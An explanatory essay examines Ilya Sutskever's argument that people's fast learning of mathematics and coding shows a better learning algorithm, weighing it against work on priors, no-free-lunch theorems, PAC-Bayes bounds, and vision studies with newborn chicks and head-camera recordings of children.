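# Fast human learning of mathematics, coding and driving as evidence of a better learning algorithm

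## What is the argument?

People learn to drive, do algebra and write computer programs from a tiny fraction of the experience that AI models get in training. Two obvious possible explanations are that people inherit a great deal of useful knowledge through evolution, and that the brain learns by a better method and so gets more out of each experience. Ilya Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher, has argued for the better method because people learn mathematics and programming well, even though both are too new for evolution to have prepared anyone for them.

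Sutskever co-wrote the 2012 paper on AlexNet, an image-recognition program that helped set off the current AI boom. He later co-founded OpenAI, was its chief scientist until 2024, and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence (SSI). He made the argument in an interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, published on 25 November 2025. The argument takes up about seven minutes of the conversation, which lasted more than an hour and a half. Sutskever was thinking aloud, so the steps below are tidier than the original.

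### How a model learns

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. An input, such as a sentence turned into numbers, passes through many layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by some of the parameters and adds up the results, and the last layer produces the output. The parameters start out random, so the first outputs are useless. During training, the program compares its output with the right answer, works out whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would reduce the error, and changes every parameter slightly in that direction. It then repeats this with more examples. The finished network's abilities come from the resulting parameter values, not from rules of grammar or arithmetic that someone wrote down.

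Developers train language models, the kind of model behind chatbots, in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model goes through a huge amount of text and at every point predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The right answer is whatever token comes next in the text, so developers can use almost any text they can find. In a later stage, which uses reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, such as a programming problem, a checker grades the attempt, and training makes the steps of successful attempts more likely.

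A trained model can also adapt without any change to its parameters. If a user types in the rules of an invented card game, the model can follow them for the rest of the conversation. This is called in-context learning, and what the model learns this way is normally lost when the conversation ends, whereas a person who has learned a card game usually still knows it the next week. The amount of data a model needs therefore depends on whether it is being trained, which takes trillions of tokens, or being taught something new after training, which may take a page.

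Sample efficiency is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. It can come from a prior, which is what the learner assumes or knows about a task before seeing any examples of it, or from the learning algorithm, which is the procedure that turns experience into changed behaviour. Suppose two people must each work out how one quantity depends on another from a set of exact measurements. Someone who assumes that the relation is a straight line needs two points, while someone who assumes nothing about its shape may need dozens. The first person's advantage comes from a prior, which would be a handicap if the relation were really a curve. In a neural network, the learning algorithm is the nudging described above. In a brain, it is whatever changes the connections between nerve cells, and nobody has a full account of it. Sutskever claims that people probably have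 the better algorithm.

### How big is the gap?

The usual figure for how much more data AI models need than people comes from Patel's essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026). Patel supposes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to some 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood. That total is consistent with sixteen waking hours a day for eighteen years. Developers train frontier models, the most capable of their day, on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Patel calls this "close to a million fold" more, which is towards the top of that range. Ten trillion tokens would be 50,000 times the human figure, a hundred trillion would be 500,000 times, and two hundred trillion would be a million times.

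Even a ratio of 50,000 is startling, but it is an awkward measure of sample efficiency. It counts only words, and adding what people see and hear raises the human total a good deal. It also compares learners who know different amounts, while sample efficiency concerns the data needed to reach the *same* level of skill. An eighteen-year-old has not read most of what people have written about contract law or organic chemistry. Sutskever partly grants this. He told Patel that a fifteen-year-old has had a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, but knows it "much more deeply somehow". We can't tell from the ratio alone how much of the extra data gives models their breadth and how much makes up for inefficient learning.

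Patel makes narrower comparisons that are closer to the skills in dispute. A student might work through a textbook problem once or twice, while GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, has the model attempt each problem hundreds to thousands of times. In Patel's view, teaching a pretrained model each new skill also takes at least hundreds of human experts to write examples and marking schemes, whereas an educated adult can pick up a new programming language without that much help. These comparisons are better evidence for Sutskever than the headline figure because the pretrained model is not starting from nothing. They are still impressions, since Patel does not give a person and a model the same unfamiliar language and count the examples each one needs.

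### The argument in steps

Sutskever began with the complaint that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", where generalising means doing well on cases that differ from the training examples. His example was a coding assistant of the time, built on a model that scored well on hard tests. When a user reported a bug, the assistant apologised and introduced a second one, and when the user reported the second, it brought back the first.

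Sutskever also compared two students, one who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career, and Sutskever said that the models are like the first student, but even more so. When Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours, Sutskever answered that such people have "it", the "it" factor, which names the ability without explaining it.

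Patel then put two questions. Why do models need so much more data than people? And why are they so much harder to teach, when a mentor can pass on a way of thinking just by talking with junior researchers and showing them some code, with no score attached to each step? Sutskever's reply, put in order, goes like this:

1. AI models need far more data than people to reach a given level of skill, and what they learn carries over less reliably to new situations.
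2. Evolution might account for the difference. Natural selection could have given people strong priors, so that each child has less left to learn.
3. For vision, hearing and locomotion this is plausible, because human ancestors depended on such abilities for many millions of years.
4. For mathematics and coding it is implausible. They are evolutionarily novel skills, too recent for natural selection to have shaped people for them.
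5. People nevertheless learn mathematics and coding quickly, and become reliable at them.
6. So whatever makes people good at learning is probably "not so much a complicated prior" as something more fundamental. People "might have just better machine learning, period."

In the middle of the conversation, Patel granted that models already beat the average person at language, mathematics and coding, and asked whether they are also better at learning. Sutskever replied, "Oh yeah, absolutely." Taken alone, that would contradict his argument, but his next sentence is about "whatever it is that makes people good at learning", so he evidently meant that people are the better learners. The argument is about what models needed to reach their level of skill, and it is compatible with models that outperform nearly everyone at mathematics.

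Sutskever argues by elimination, and the words "probably" and "might" in the last step are his own. He doubts that evolution supplied detailed content for these particular skills, but he does not deny that evolution matters. Brains evolved, so a good learning algorithm would also be a product of evolution.

The argument is weakest in the move from step 4 to step 6. Algebra's recency rules out a prior specifically for algebra, but students might still do algebra using much older abilities, or things they learned in the years before anyone showed them an equation. Sutskever does not address either possibility. Step 5 also has less support than it seems to. He gives no figure for how long people take to learn mathematics or programming and treats their speed as common knowledge, though most people who can do algebra spent years at school before they could.

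Patel's essay reaches a similar conclusion from the size of the genome. The human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2% codes for proteins, while a frontier model's parameters take up terabytes, so the genes have no room for anything like a pretrained model. Patel thinks it more likely that evolution found good settings for the learning process, together with good loss functions (the measures of error that training tries to reduce), and that the equivalent of training still happens within a lifetime. Unlike Sutskever's argument, this one doesn't depend on how old a skill is, so it should apply to seeing and walking as much as to calculus. Any inherited knowledge does have to be compact, but it can still be powerful. For example, "assume a straight line" takes four words to state and saves dozens of measurements.

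### What Sutskever concedes

He first named three recent skills that evolution probably doesn't explain, "language and math and coding", and then narrowed the list to "especially math and coding". The narrowing is sensible, because people have talked for far longer than they have written equations, and whether natural selection adapted humans for language is an old and unresolved dispute. The argument therefore has to rest on mathematics and coding.

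Driving came up repeatedly, but it is mixed evidence for a better learning algorithm. Sutskever credited the AI researcher Yann LeCun with the observation that a young person learns to drive in about ten hours of practice, but he pointed out that human vision is already very good by that age. He remembered being excited about cars at five and was fairly sure that he could already recognise them well enough to drive. Since a five-year-old spends most of the time at home and sees little variety, he said that evolution might explain this ability. He conceded more readily that people may have "some unbelievable prior" for locomotion, since even squirrels needed it. Learning to drive in ten hours may therefore reflect how much a teenager can already do before the first lesson.

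Sutskever makes a less obvious concession about emotion. When Patel asked how a new driver improves without a teacher's marks, he pointed to the value function, a reinforcement learning term for an estimate, available partway through a task, of how well things are going. A chess player who loses a piece can tell that something went wrong before the game ends, and learner drivers sense at once how badly they are driving. Earlier in the interview, Sutskever had suggested that emotions modulate the human value function in a way "hardcoded by evolution". The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* highlighted this idea as his possible explanation of why people learn so efficiently.

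If that is right, part of what makes people fast learners is inherited after all. Sutskever's partial answer is that emotions are fairly simple, and that simple things stay useful across a very broad range of situations, including ones our ancestors never met. An inherited sense of "this is going badly" would not be a complicated prior. But it would be hard to say whether it belonged to the learner's starting knowledge or to the learning algorithm, and his conclusion depends on that distinction.

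The evidence for the emotional part is slight. Sutskever was recalling something he had read about a man who lost all emotion through brain damage, still spoke well and solved small puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a critical commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the injury may have left some emotion intact and may have damaged reasoning directly. It also calls the interview's big analogies, such as the one between pretraining and the evolution of vision, "seat-of-the-pants speculation".

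Sutskever also said that human neurons may do more computing than researchers think, which could make human-like learning harder to reproduce. When Patel pressed him on how human learning works, he said he had many opinions but that circumstances kept him from sharing them. He said only that people are proof that such learning is possible, and that he believes some machine-learning principle lies behind it. Outsiders can therefore assess the argument that a better method exists, but not his candidate for that method, which the company he runs has raised billions of dollars to pursue.

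He expects present methods to "go some distance and then peter out", and he estimated that a system that learns as well as a person is 5 to 20 years away. He also wondered whether it is hard to get an AI to learn human values and pursue them dependably because AIs generalise unreliably, in which case a better learner might be easier to make safe. He said these questions can't be answered yet.

### Since the interview

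Within days, Sutskever clarified on X that scaling up current methods would keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing. This is consistent with what he had told Patel, that a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference without transforming everything, and it does not change the argument about human learning.

Sutskever does not appear to have restated or revised that argument in 2026. On 27 July NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment in SSI and a supply of chips that would increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. Sutskever said in the announcement, "We have research that is worthy of scaling up", but did not say whether that research uses the principle he would not discuss with Patel. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* described him as silent, while Gavin Baker, one of his investors, said that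 a first model was imminent. The article also reported speculation that the model updates its own parameters as it reads, which would be a step towards the lasting learning that people do. Neither Sutskever nor SSI had confirmed the speculation.

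## Can a better algorithm be told apart from better prior knowledge?

When Sutskever told Patel that fast human learning of mathematics and coding points towards a better learning algorithm, he treated speed as a way to tell a better algorithm from better prior knowledge. Speed alone can't separate them, because either one could let a person learn from the same small number of examples.

### Counting the examples

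Bayes' rule, the standard mathematical account of how to revise a belief in the light of evidence, keeps the two contributions apart. Suppose a learner is weighing up many possible rules, one of which is h, and then sees some data d. The probability of h after the data is its probability beforehand, multiplied by how strongly h predicted the data, and divided by how strongly all the candidate rules together predicted it:

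P(h | d) = P(h) × P(d | h) / P(d)

P(h) is the prior, and the rest comes from the examples. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Bayes' rule*, takes the logarithm of the odds, which turns the multiplication into addition. The log odds after seeing the data equal the log odds before plus a term for the evidence. In base 2 the unit is the bit, and each bit of evidence doubles the odds in favour of a rule. A learner that starts by giving the right rule a probability of 1 in 16, or 2⁻⁴, needs about 4 bits to make it as probable as all its rivals combined, while one that starts at about 1 in a million, or 2⁻²⁰, needs 20.

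This gives an idealised count:

examples needed = bits of surprise in the right answer ÷ bits extracted per example

The surprise is log₂(1/P(h)), so it is large for a rule that the learner thought unlikely. Here is the count for an invented person and an invented machine, first on an ordinary task and then on a scrambled version, in which meaningless shapes replace the familiar pictures and symbols so that the person's knowledge no longer helps.

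| Learner and task | Starting probability of the right rule | Bits of surprise | Bits extracted per example | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, ordinary task | 2⁻⁴ | 4 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Machine, ordinary task | 2⁻²⁰ | 20 | 0.1 | 200 |
| Person, scrambled task | 2⁻²⁰ | 20 | 0.5 | 40 |
| Machine, scrambled task | 2⁻²⁰ | 20 | 0.1 | 200 |

On the ordinary task, the machine needs 25 times as many examples as the person. A factor of 5 comes from its worse prior, which leaves it 20 bits to learn instead of 4. Another factor of 5 comes from its worse extraction, which is 0.1 bits per example instead of 0.5. Scrambling the task removes the person's better prior, so only the fivefold difference in extraction remains.

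Nobody could have worked this out from the 8 and the 200 alone. A person who started from the machine's 2⁻²⁰ and extracted 2.5 bits per example would also have needed 8 examples, as would a person who started from 2⁻² and extracted 0.25 bits per example. But the answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most one bit on average. If the 8 examples were of that kind, a person who started from 2⁻²⁰ would have needed a good deal of luck to learn from so few. Very fast learning from little evidence is therefore a sign of a strong prior, because no algorithm can extract information that the examples don't contain.

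The two advantages also change differently as learning goes on, because a better prior saves a fixed amount of evidence, while better extraction helps with every example. Suppose both learners on the ordinary task must be 99% sure of the right rule, instead of reaching even odds as before. Each needs between 6 and 7 more bits. The person now needs about 21 examples and the machine about 266, so the ratio falls from 25 to about 13. It keeps falling towards 5 as we demand more certainty, because the prior eventually stops mattering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes the general result that, as evidence accumulates, the probability of false hypotheses very probably approaches 0 and that of the true one may approach 1. Comparing whole learning curves would thus be more informative than the usual comparison of totals.

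Counting bits per example separates the algorithm from prior knowledge less cleanly than it appears to. The number of bits an example can provide depends on which rules the learner still considers plausible, because an example that all of them predict equally well doesn't help the learner choose between them. It also depends on who chose the example. A teacher can raise the bits per example, without changing the student's learning algorithm, by picking a case that distinguishes between the remaining rules.

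### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, a family of results from the 1990s, rule out an algorithm good enough to do without a prior altogether. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) restates the first of these theorems, which he proved: if every possible problem is equally likely, all learning algorithms perform equally well on cases outside their training data.

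Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with an example. Every morning for three days, you guess whether your oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier days. There are 8 possible histories of three bowls and 128 possible ways of guessing. Each way of guessing makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. This holds both for someone who expects tomorrow to be like today and for someone who expects the opposite.

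A puzzle in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows why a learner with no preferences among functions cannot generalise. An unknown function turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. It turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11, and the puzzle is to say what it turns 0 into. Nearly everyone will say 0, although 19¹⁶ functions, about 288 quintillion, fit the three examples and are split equally among the 19 possible answers. By the count above, a learner that considers all functions equally likely faces about 81 bits of surprise. It gets about 4.25 bits from each example and uses all of them, but it still needs 19 examples, which is the complete list of answers. A learner that favours simple functions can settle on "leave the number alone" after one example.

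Wolpert showed that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the distribution of problems it is used on, so no algorithm can be best on every conceivable problem. Sutskever's claim that people "have just better machine learning, period" therefore has to be about the problems people actually face, and part of what makes their algorithm better may be its assumptions about those problems.

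Sterkenburg and Grünwald's analysis is more favorable to Sutskever than that suggests. They point out that giving every possible problem equal weight amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, and that nobody has given a good reason to do so. They also distinguish algorithms that take in only data from algorithms that take in data and a separate model, meaning a set of candidate rules that embodies some bias. An algorithm of the second kind can meaningfully be called better than another if it does better with the same data and the same model. The scrambled task compares person and machine in this way, and Sutskever's conclusion depends on that comparison.

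### Can one bias serve many tasks?

Many people once took the theorems to mean that each kind of problem needs its own specialized learner. If that were true, learning algebra quickly would require an inductive bias for algebra, and Sutskever could reasonably say that evolution would not have supplied one.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, reply that real problems are very different from a random draw from all possible ones. A dataset's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Almost every dataset drawn at random has no pattern, so no program much shorter than the data can produce it. Real datasets compress well, so a single preference for simple rules can help with many of them. To test this, the researchers took tables of data on topics such as ad clicks and airline delays, rearranged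 them into images, and trained computer-vision networks on them. The position of a number in such an image means nothing, so the networks' built-in assumptions about pictures were useless. The networks still generalised, and mathematical guarantees based on their preference for simplicity accounted for most of their accuracy. Even untrained language models with random parameters favoured simple continuations of number sequences.

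This matters for mathematics and programming because people built both from short rules that are applied repeatedly. A general preference for simple, reusable rules could speed up the learning of algebra even though humans did not evolve to solve equations. Such a prior need not be complicated. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) fitted curves to data using a polynomial with powers up to the fifteenth, and penalised higher powers more heavily. The polynomial could describe very intricate curves but used the high powers only when they were needed to fit the data. Across datasets of different sizes and complexity, it did as well as or better than both a simple polynomial and an unpenalised one. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias, one that prefers some answers without forbidding any.

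Treating simplicity as the answer has two difficulties. The first is that it assumes a particular prior, which was Wolpert's objection to an earlier attempt to refute no-free-lunch with the theory of program length. The vision-network experiments partly answer this with evidence that the assumption fits data people care about. The second is that simplicity depends on the language used to describe things. Ebtekar and colleagues note that any prior counts as a preference for simplicity in some language. They propose instead to measure how accessible something is from the information a learner already has. Conveying *Hamlet* normally takes the whole play, but the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough for a reader who has memorised it. Similarly, the rule for solving a linear equation may be short for a student who has spent years on arithmetic and very long for one who hasn't.

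Ebtekar and colleagues prove that evolution could not have found a good bias by trial and error starting from nothing, because learning which biases work is itself a learning problem. In their toy model, each creature is born with a fixed function on the numbers 0 to 18 and survives a day only if it handles that day's number correctly. If the first population contains all functions in equal shares, the survivors of three days do no better than chance on the fourth. Selection can only sharpen an existing bias. Nature has such a bias, since molecules form simple mechanisms far more readily than complicated ones.

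The same paper shows a limit on what better algorithms can achieve. Solomonoff induction is an ideal method that treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis, gives shorter programs more weight, and updates by Bayes' rule. Nobody can run it because it would take unlimited computing. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that if Solomonoff induction has access to everything the learner already knows, a rival can predict better by more than a fixed constant only if it contains extra information about the data. So with unlimited computing, any further difference in sample efficiency comes from knowledge. Brains and neural networks have limited computing, so one can still be a better learner than the other by coming closer to the ideal.

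### What a good prior is worth

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") put a price on a poor prior, and they hold even for learners that don't follow Bayes' rule. David McAllester introduced them in the late 1990s. The classical version, as *Integral Probability Metrics PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2022) gives it, comes to this:

error on new cases ≤ error on the training examples + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ)) / (2(m − 1))]

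P is a distribution over possible rules, fixed before the learner sees any data. Q is the learner's final distribution over rules, and m is the number of examples. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q has moved from P. If the learner settles on a single rule, the divergence equals the surprise of that rule under P, measured in natural logarithms instead of bits.

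For 95% confidence that error on new cases will exceed training error by at most 10 percentage points, the bound requires about 610 examples with the better prior from the table (2⁻⁴) and about 1,200 with the worse one (2⁻²⁰). The better prior gives the right rule 65,536 times as much probability but only halves the number of examples, because the bound depends only on the logarithm of the prior probability, and the confidence term, which is the same in both cases, makes up much of the total. These are worst-case guarantees, and real learners may need far fewer examples.

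The bound has no term for the learning algorithm. It applies to any Q, however the learner arrived at it, so a better algorithm shows up only as a Q that fits the examples well and stays fairly close to P. A good bound also doesn't show that a brain or a network contains P. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) stresses that P is a device for the analysis, which the learner may or may not use. We can therefore use the theory to work out how much a good bias would help, but not to determine whether people have one.

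### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, tried to build the distinction into a definition. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across some range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and how much generalisation the tasks demand. Schematically, each task contributes:

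(skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

Skill is the average score on test cases, and Chollet defines the other three in terms of program length. A learner's prior on a task is the fraction of the shortest good solution that its initial state already supplies. Experience is the relevant and new information in the examples, so noisy data and pointless repetition don't count. If a slow learner needs 100 examples to absorb what a fast one absorbs in 10, all 100 count as experience. These quantities are impractical to measure in full, and Chollet recommends comparing only learners with similar priors, on the same tasks and at the same level of skill. The games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) apply this by leaving out language and cultural knowledge and counting moves.

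*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it grants that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence. Chollet did not claim that his was the one true definition. For Sutskever's argument, the label matters less than the denominator. *The data black hole at the center of AI* suspects that developers have been improving the wrong part of the ratio. It doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years and attributes most of the gain to wider and better data. Such data give a model a better prior for the next task but may not increase the number of bits it extracts per example.

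Chollet made an argument very similar to Sutskever's. Nobody is born with knowledge of chess or a specific predisposition for it, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn. But Chollet attributes people's efficiency in learning to inherited priors, which he sorts into three groups. Reflexes and other low-level priors help infants control their bodies. Knowledge priors cover such things as objects, agents, small numbers and space. Meta-learning priors govern how people learn, and may include the assumptions that the world has a modular, hierarchical structure and that events have causes. Chollet would correct for the knowledge priors in a fair test, but not for the meta-learning priors, because "they *are* intelligence".

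By that standard, some of what Sutskever calls better machine learning consists of assumptions about the world. Chollet concedes in a footnote that the boundary is partly a matter of taste, and says the brain's machinery for navigating in two dimensions could go on either side.

### What novelty rules out

There are at least four possible reasons why people learn mathematics and code quickly, and the fact that these skills are new is evidence against only one of them.

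| Possible source | Does newness count against it? | Where people should be fast | What should slow them down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited knowledge specific to the skill | Yes | Tasks like those their ancestors faced | Any task with no ancestral counterpart |
| An inherited general bias | No | Old or new skills with the kind of structure the bias favours | Arbitrary rules, or rules that run against the bias |
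| An inherited procedure that extracts more per example | No | All kinds of material, including arbitrary material | Nothing specific to familiar tasks: the lead should survive scrambling |
| Transfer from older abilities | No | New skills that overlap with old ones | Disguising the overlap, or lacking the earlier experience |

A general bias or a better procedure could have evolved for other reasons and still be just as useful in a classroom. Transfer is easy to overlook because the abilities people reuse may not be inherited. A fifteen-year-old who starts programming already has fluent language, years of arithmetic and a lot of practice at following instructions. All of this is part of the prior for programming, though little of it need be genetic.

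Chollet gives an example of an old ability transferring to a new task. People find nearly the shortest route through a modest number of points on a flat map, but when asked for the longest route through the same points, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. Our ancestors did not have to solve either version as a formal puzzle, but people are good at the shortest-route version because it resembles finding one's way. The example concerns problem-solving, not the speed of learning, so it shows only that people's ability on a recent task can rest on a much older one.

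To separate the four, an experimenter can take prior knowledge away from people, as in the scrambled task, or give a machine the background that people have. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, described a thought experiment of the second kind in a 2026 discussion on the forum LessWrong. An existing general learning algorithm gets the equivalent of eighteen years of roaming through virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then thirty hours in a real car. Byrnes is confident that no such algorithm would drive as well as a person, since otherwise someone would have built self-driving cars that way. If he is right, childhood learning cannot be the whole explanation, but the remaining gap could still come from an inherited bias, because the experiment does not equalise what people inherit.

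Scrambling has the opposite weakness, because it may not bring people down to the machine's starting point. A task with meaningless shapes may still have a simple rule, and a person who favours simple rules keeps that advantage. In the invented example, if scrambling left the person with 10 bits of surprise instead of 20, the person would need 20 examples. The gap would be tenfold, and an experimenter who assumed equal priors would credit the algorithm with twice its real share. Scrambling can also leave a person further from the right rule than a learner with no expectations, as may happen in a game where things fall upwards. With 30 bits of surprise, the person would need 60 examples, and the measured advantage would shrink to about threefold even though the person still learned as much from each example.

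## How much of fast seeing and walking comes from evolution?

Sutskever credited evolution with human vision and locomotion, and based his argument on mathematics and coding instead. He may have given evolution too much credit for vision. Scrambling a task removes a learner's prior knowledge, but psychologists can also limit experience through controlled rearing, in which they control everything a newborn animal sees. Whatever the animal can do afterwards must come from its genes or from the little they showed it.

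### Chicks raised with one object

Newly hatched chicks suit this method because they walk on their first day and can grow up without a parent. They also imprint, meaning they stay close to the first conspicuous moving thing they see, so an experimenter can tell what a chick recognises by watching where it goes.

*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Justin Wood hatched 35 chicks in darkness and raised each one alone in a chamber with two display walls. For the first week, each chick saw only one object, a virtual one that turned back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds. In the second week, for 20 minutes of every hour, one wall showed this object and the other showed an unfamiliar one. The familiar object now appeared in 12 ranges of viewing angle,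 11 of them new to the chick.

The chicks preferred their familiar object at the old angle and at all 11 new ones. They did so even when rotating it changed its image more than replacing it with the unfamiliar object would have, so they can't simply have been matching images. In *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, Wood and Wood (2015) reduced the input further and found that three images of an object, 15 degrees apart, were enough.

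Learning this fast from so little suggests a strong prior, and the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke has long argued that perceiving objects depends on innate systems for tracking and representing them. But the speed suggests a strong prior only if a week with one object provides little evidence.

Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) tested the assumption in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* They rebuilt Wood's chamber in a video-game engine and moved a virtual animal around it with a camera on its head. For each of the four versions of the experiment, they recorded 80,000 small images at ten a second, or a little over two hours of looking. They then trained vision transformers only on these images. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and learns from its data which patches to relate to which. It doesn't even start with the assumption that neighbouring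 patches belong together.

The training used no labels and adjusted the network to give similar internal descriptions to images within about 300 milliseconds of each other and different ones to images further apart. An object keeps its identity as it turns, so a network trained this way tends to treat different views of it as one thing. The researchers then froze the network and trained a simple classifier to tell Wood's two objects apart from the network's internal descriptions. The transformers did as well as the chicks or better. Untrained ones did worst, and scores rose as the number of images went from 1,250 to 10,000 to 80,000.

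The classifier had help that the chicks didn't. In the main test, it was trained on labelled images of both objects from 11 of the 12 ranges of angle and tested on the twelfth, whereas a chick had seen one object from one range. When the researchers gave the classifier labelled images from a single range, the transformers still scored well above chance, and the paper reports that they did about as well as the chicks. A version with no labels anywhere also beat chance, but that is a weaker result than matching the chicks. The experiment is good evidence that the images contain enough information, but weaker evidence that the network can use it as a chick does.

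Pandey and colleagues calculate that a chick gets about 430,000 images on its first day, assuming its brain learns from a new image every tenth of a second and it sleeps half the time. That would be some 3 million in the training week. The transformers had far fewer distinct images but went through them 100 times, for a total of 8 million viewings. These counts are rough, but they differ by far less than the 50,000-fold gap between language models and people.

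Convolutional networks, which have built-in assumptions that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in a picture, beat the transformers by 7.3% on the same views. These assumptions help, but this task can be solved without them.

It may not even be the prior that chicks have. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features of Objects* reports three rearing experiments in which chicks recognised solid objects but failed with line drawings of them.

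*Common Visual Learning Constraints in Transformers and Newborn Brains* (Pandey et al., 2024) found that transformers fail on line drawings, as newborn chicks do, while convolutional networks succeed. Chicks and transformers may fail for different reasons, so this is only a hint that chicks start with as few assumptions about pictures as transformers do.

Shape perception has been harder to explain as something chicks learn. After a week with a single object, chicks sort new objects by shape and not by colour, and it seemed unlikely that they could have learned this from one object. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025), in *Computational origins of shape perception*, put transformers in a simulation of that experiment. Before training, the networks grouped objects by colour, and afterwards they grouped them by shape. When the researchers restricted where the virtual animal could look or move, shape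 perception failed to develop. It depended on a variety of views, which an animal gets just by walking around.

This shows that learning could produce the chicks' abilities, but not that it does. The networks were also tested on only part of the chicks' problem. They did not have to decide what to look at, approach it, or stay with it for a week, all of which chicks do without instruction.

### Children with cameras on their heads

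Researchers can't raise a child in a chamber with one object, but they can record roughly what a child sees with a head-mounted camera. In SAYCam, the most widely used set of these recordings, three children known as S, A and Y wore a camera for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months, producing 472 hours of video.

Orhan and Lake (2023), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, trained networks on each child's video separately, without labels. They then tested the networks on nine tasks, such as naming the object in a photograph, training only a thin final layer on labelled examples. They compared the scores with those of the same kind of network trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million photographs. The network trained on 194 hours of video from S reached 70% of the ImageNet network's score on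 average, about the same as one trained on a tenth of ImageNet. The networks trained on A and Y reached 67% and 65%, and an untrained network reached 19%. The child-trained networks were weak on detail. Given the top half of a picture of a dog, they could continue its colour and rough outline but had trouble producing plausible legs.

A network trained on S's video could find cars, among other things. After learning from labelled frames which ones contained a car, it could often locate the car within the frame without having been given its position. Sutskever remembers recognising cars much better than this at the age of five, well enough to drive.

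His memory is plausible. Orhan and Lake cite comparisons from 2020 and 2022 in which four- and five-year-olds beat capable vision models at recognising objects. But a five-year-old has been awake for about 22,000 hours, more than a hundred times the length of S's recordings. Orhan and Lake expect their networks to improve with that much video but can't say by how much. Until someone trains them on it, either a strong visual prior or five years of ordinary learning could explain a five-year-old's skill with cars.

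Learning to name common objects takes less data than one might expect. According to *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025), a 2024 model learned words from 600,285 video frames in S's recordings, paired with 37,500 things that adults said to the child. On scenes from S's own life, the model matched words to pictures about as accurately as CLIP, which OpenAI trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) extends the method to all three children, with seven times as much transcribed speech.

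The most informative of the newer studies keeps the data the same and changes the learner. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) used 868 hours of head-camera video from 34 children, about three months of waking life. They trained a network to fill in a video frame from a random 10% of its patches and the full frame from a fraction of a second earlier. Because so little of the later frame is visible, the network has to take the appearance of things from the earlier frame and their motion from the later one.

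The researchers could then use the trained network for visual tasks without further training. To find the edges of an object, they altered the input as if one small patch had moved, and looked at which other pixels the network predicted would move with it. To judge distance, they compared the network's responses to the views from two eyes. The network scored over 90% on a test of which of two points is further away, and came close to specialised systems trained on labelled data at tracking motion and picking out objects. A network trained on 132 hours of video from a single child did about as well on most tasks, even when it was trained on the video only once, in roughly the order the child had experienced it.

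After training on its usual large dataset, V-JEPA2, a leading video model, got nearly everything right on a test of simple physics, such as what happens to an object when a hand pushes it. The network of Aw and colleagues did as well after training on the children's video, but V-JEPA2 trained on that video did not. Their network also became much worse when they spread the hidden patches evenly over both frames. The amount learned from the same data thus changed a great deal, which is what Sutskever's "better machine learning" would look like, in the domain where he had conceded that evolution was responsible.

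The design still has something like an inherited part. The researchers wrote the procedures for finding edges and judging distance by hand, and performance fell on every task when they replaced those procedures with a generic one. They suggest that evolution could have wired similar routines into the brain, and they call this combination of innate structure and routines with learned knowledge "architectural nativism". They compared the network mainly with other AI systems because almost no comparable tests of children exist. The network also learned no categories, so it could not tell a car from a cow.

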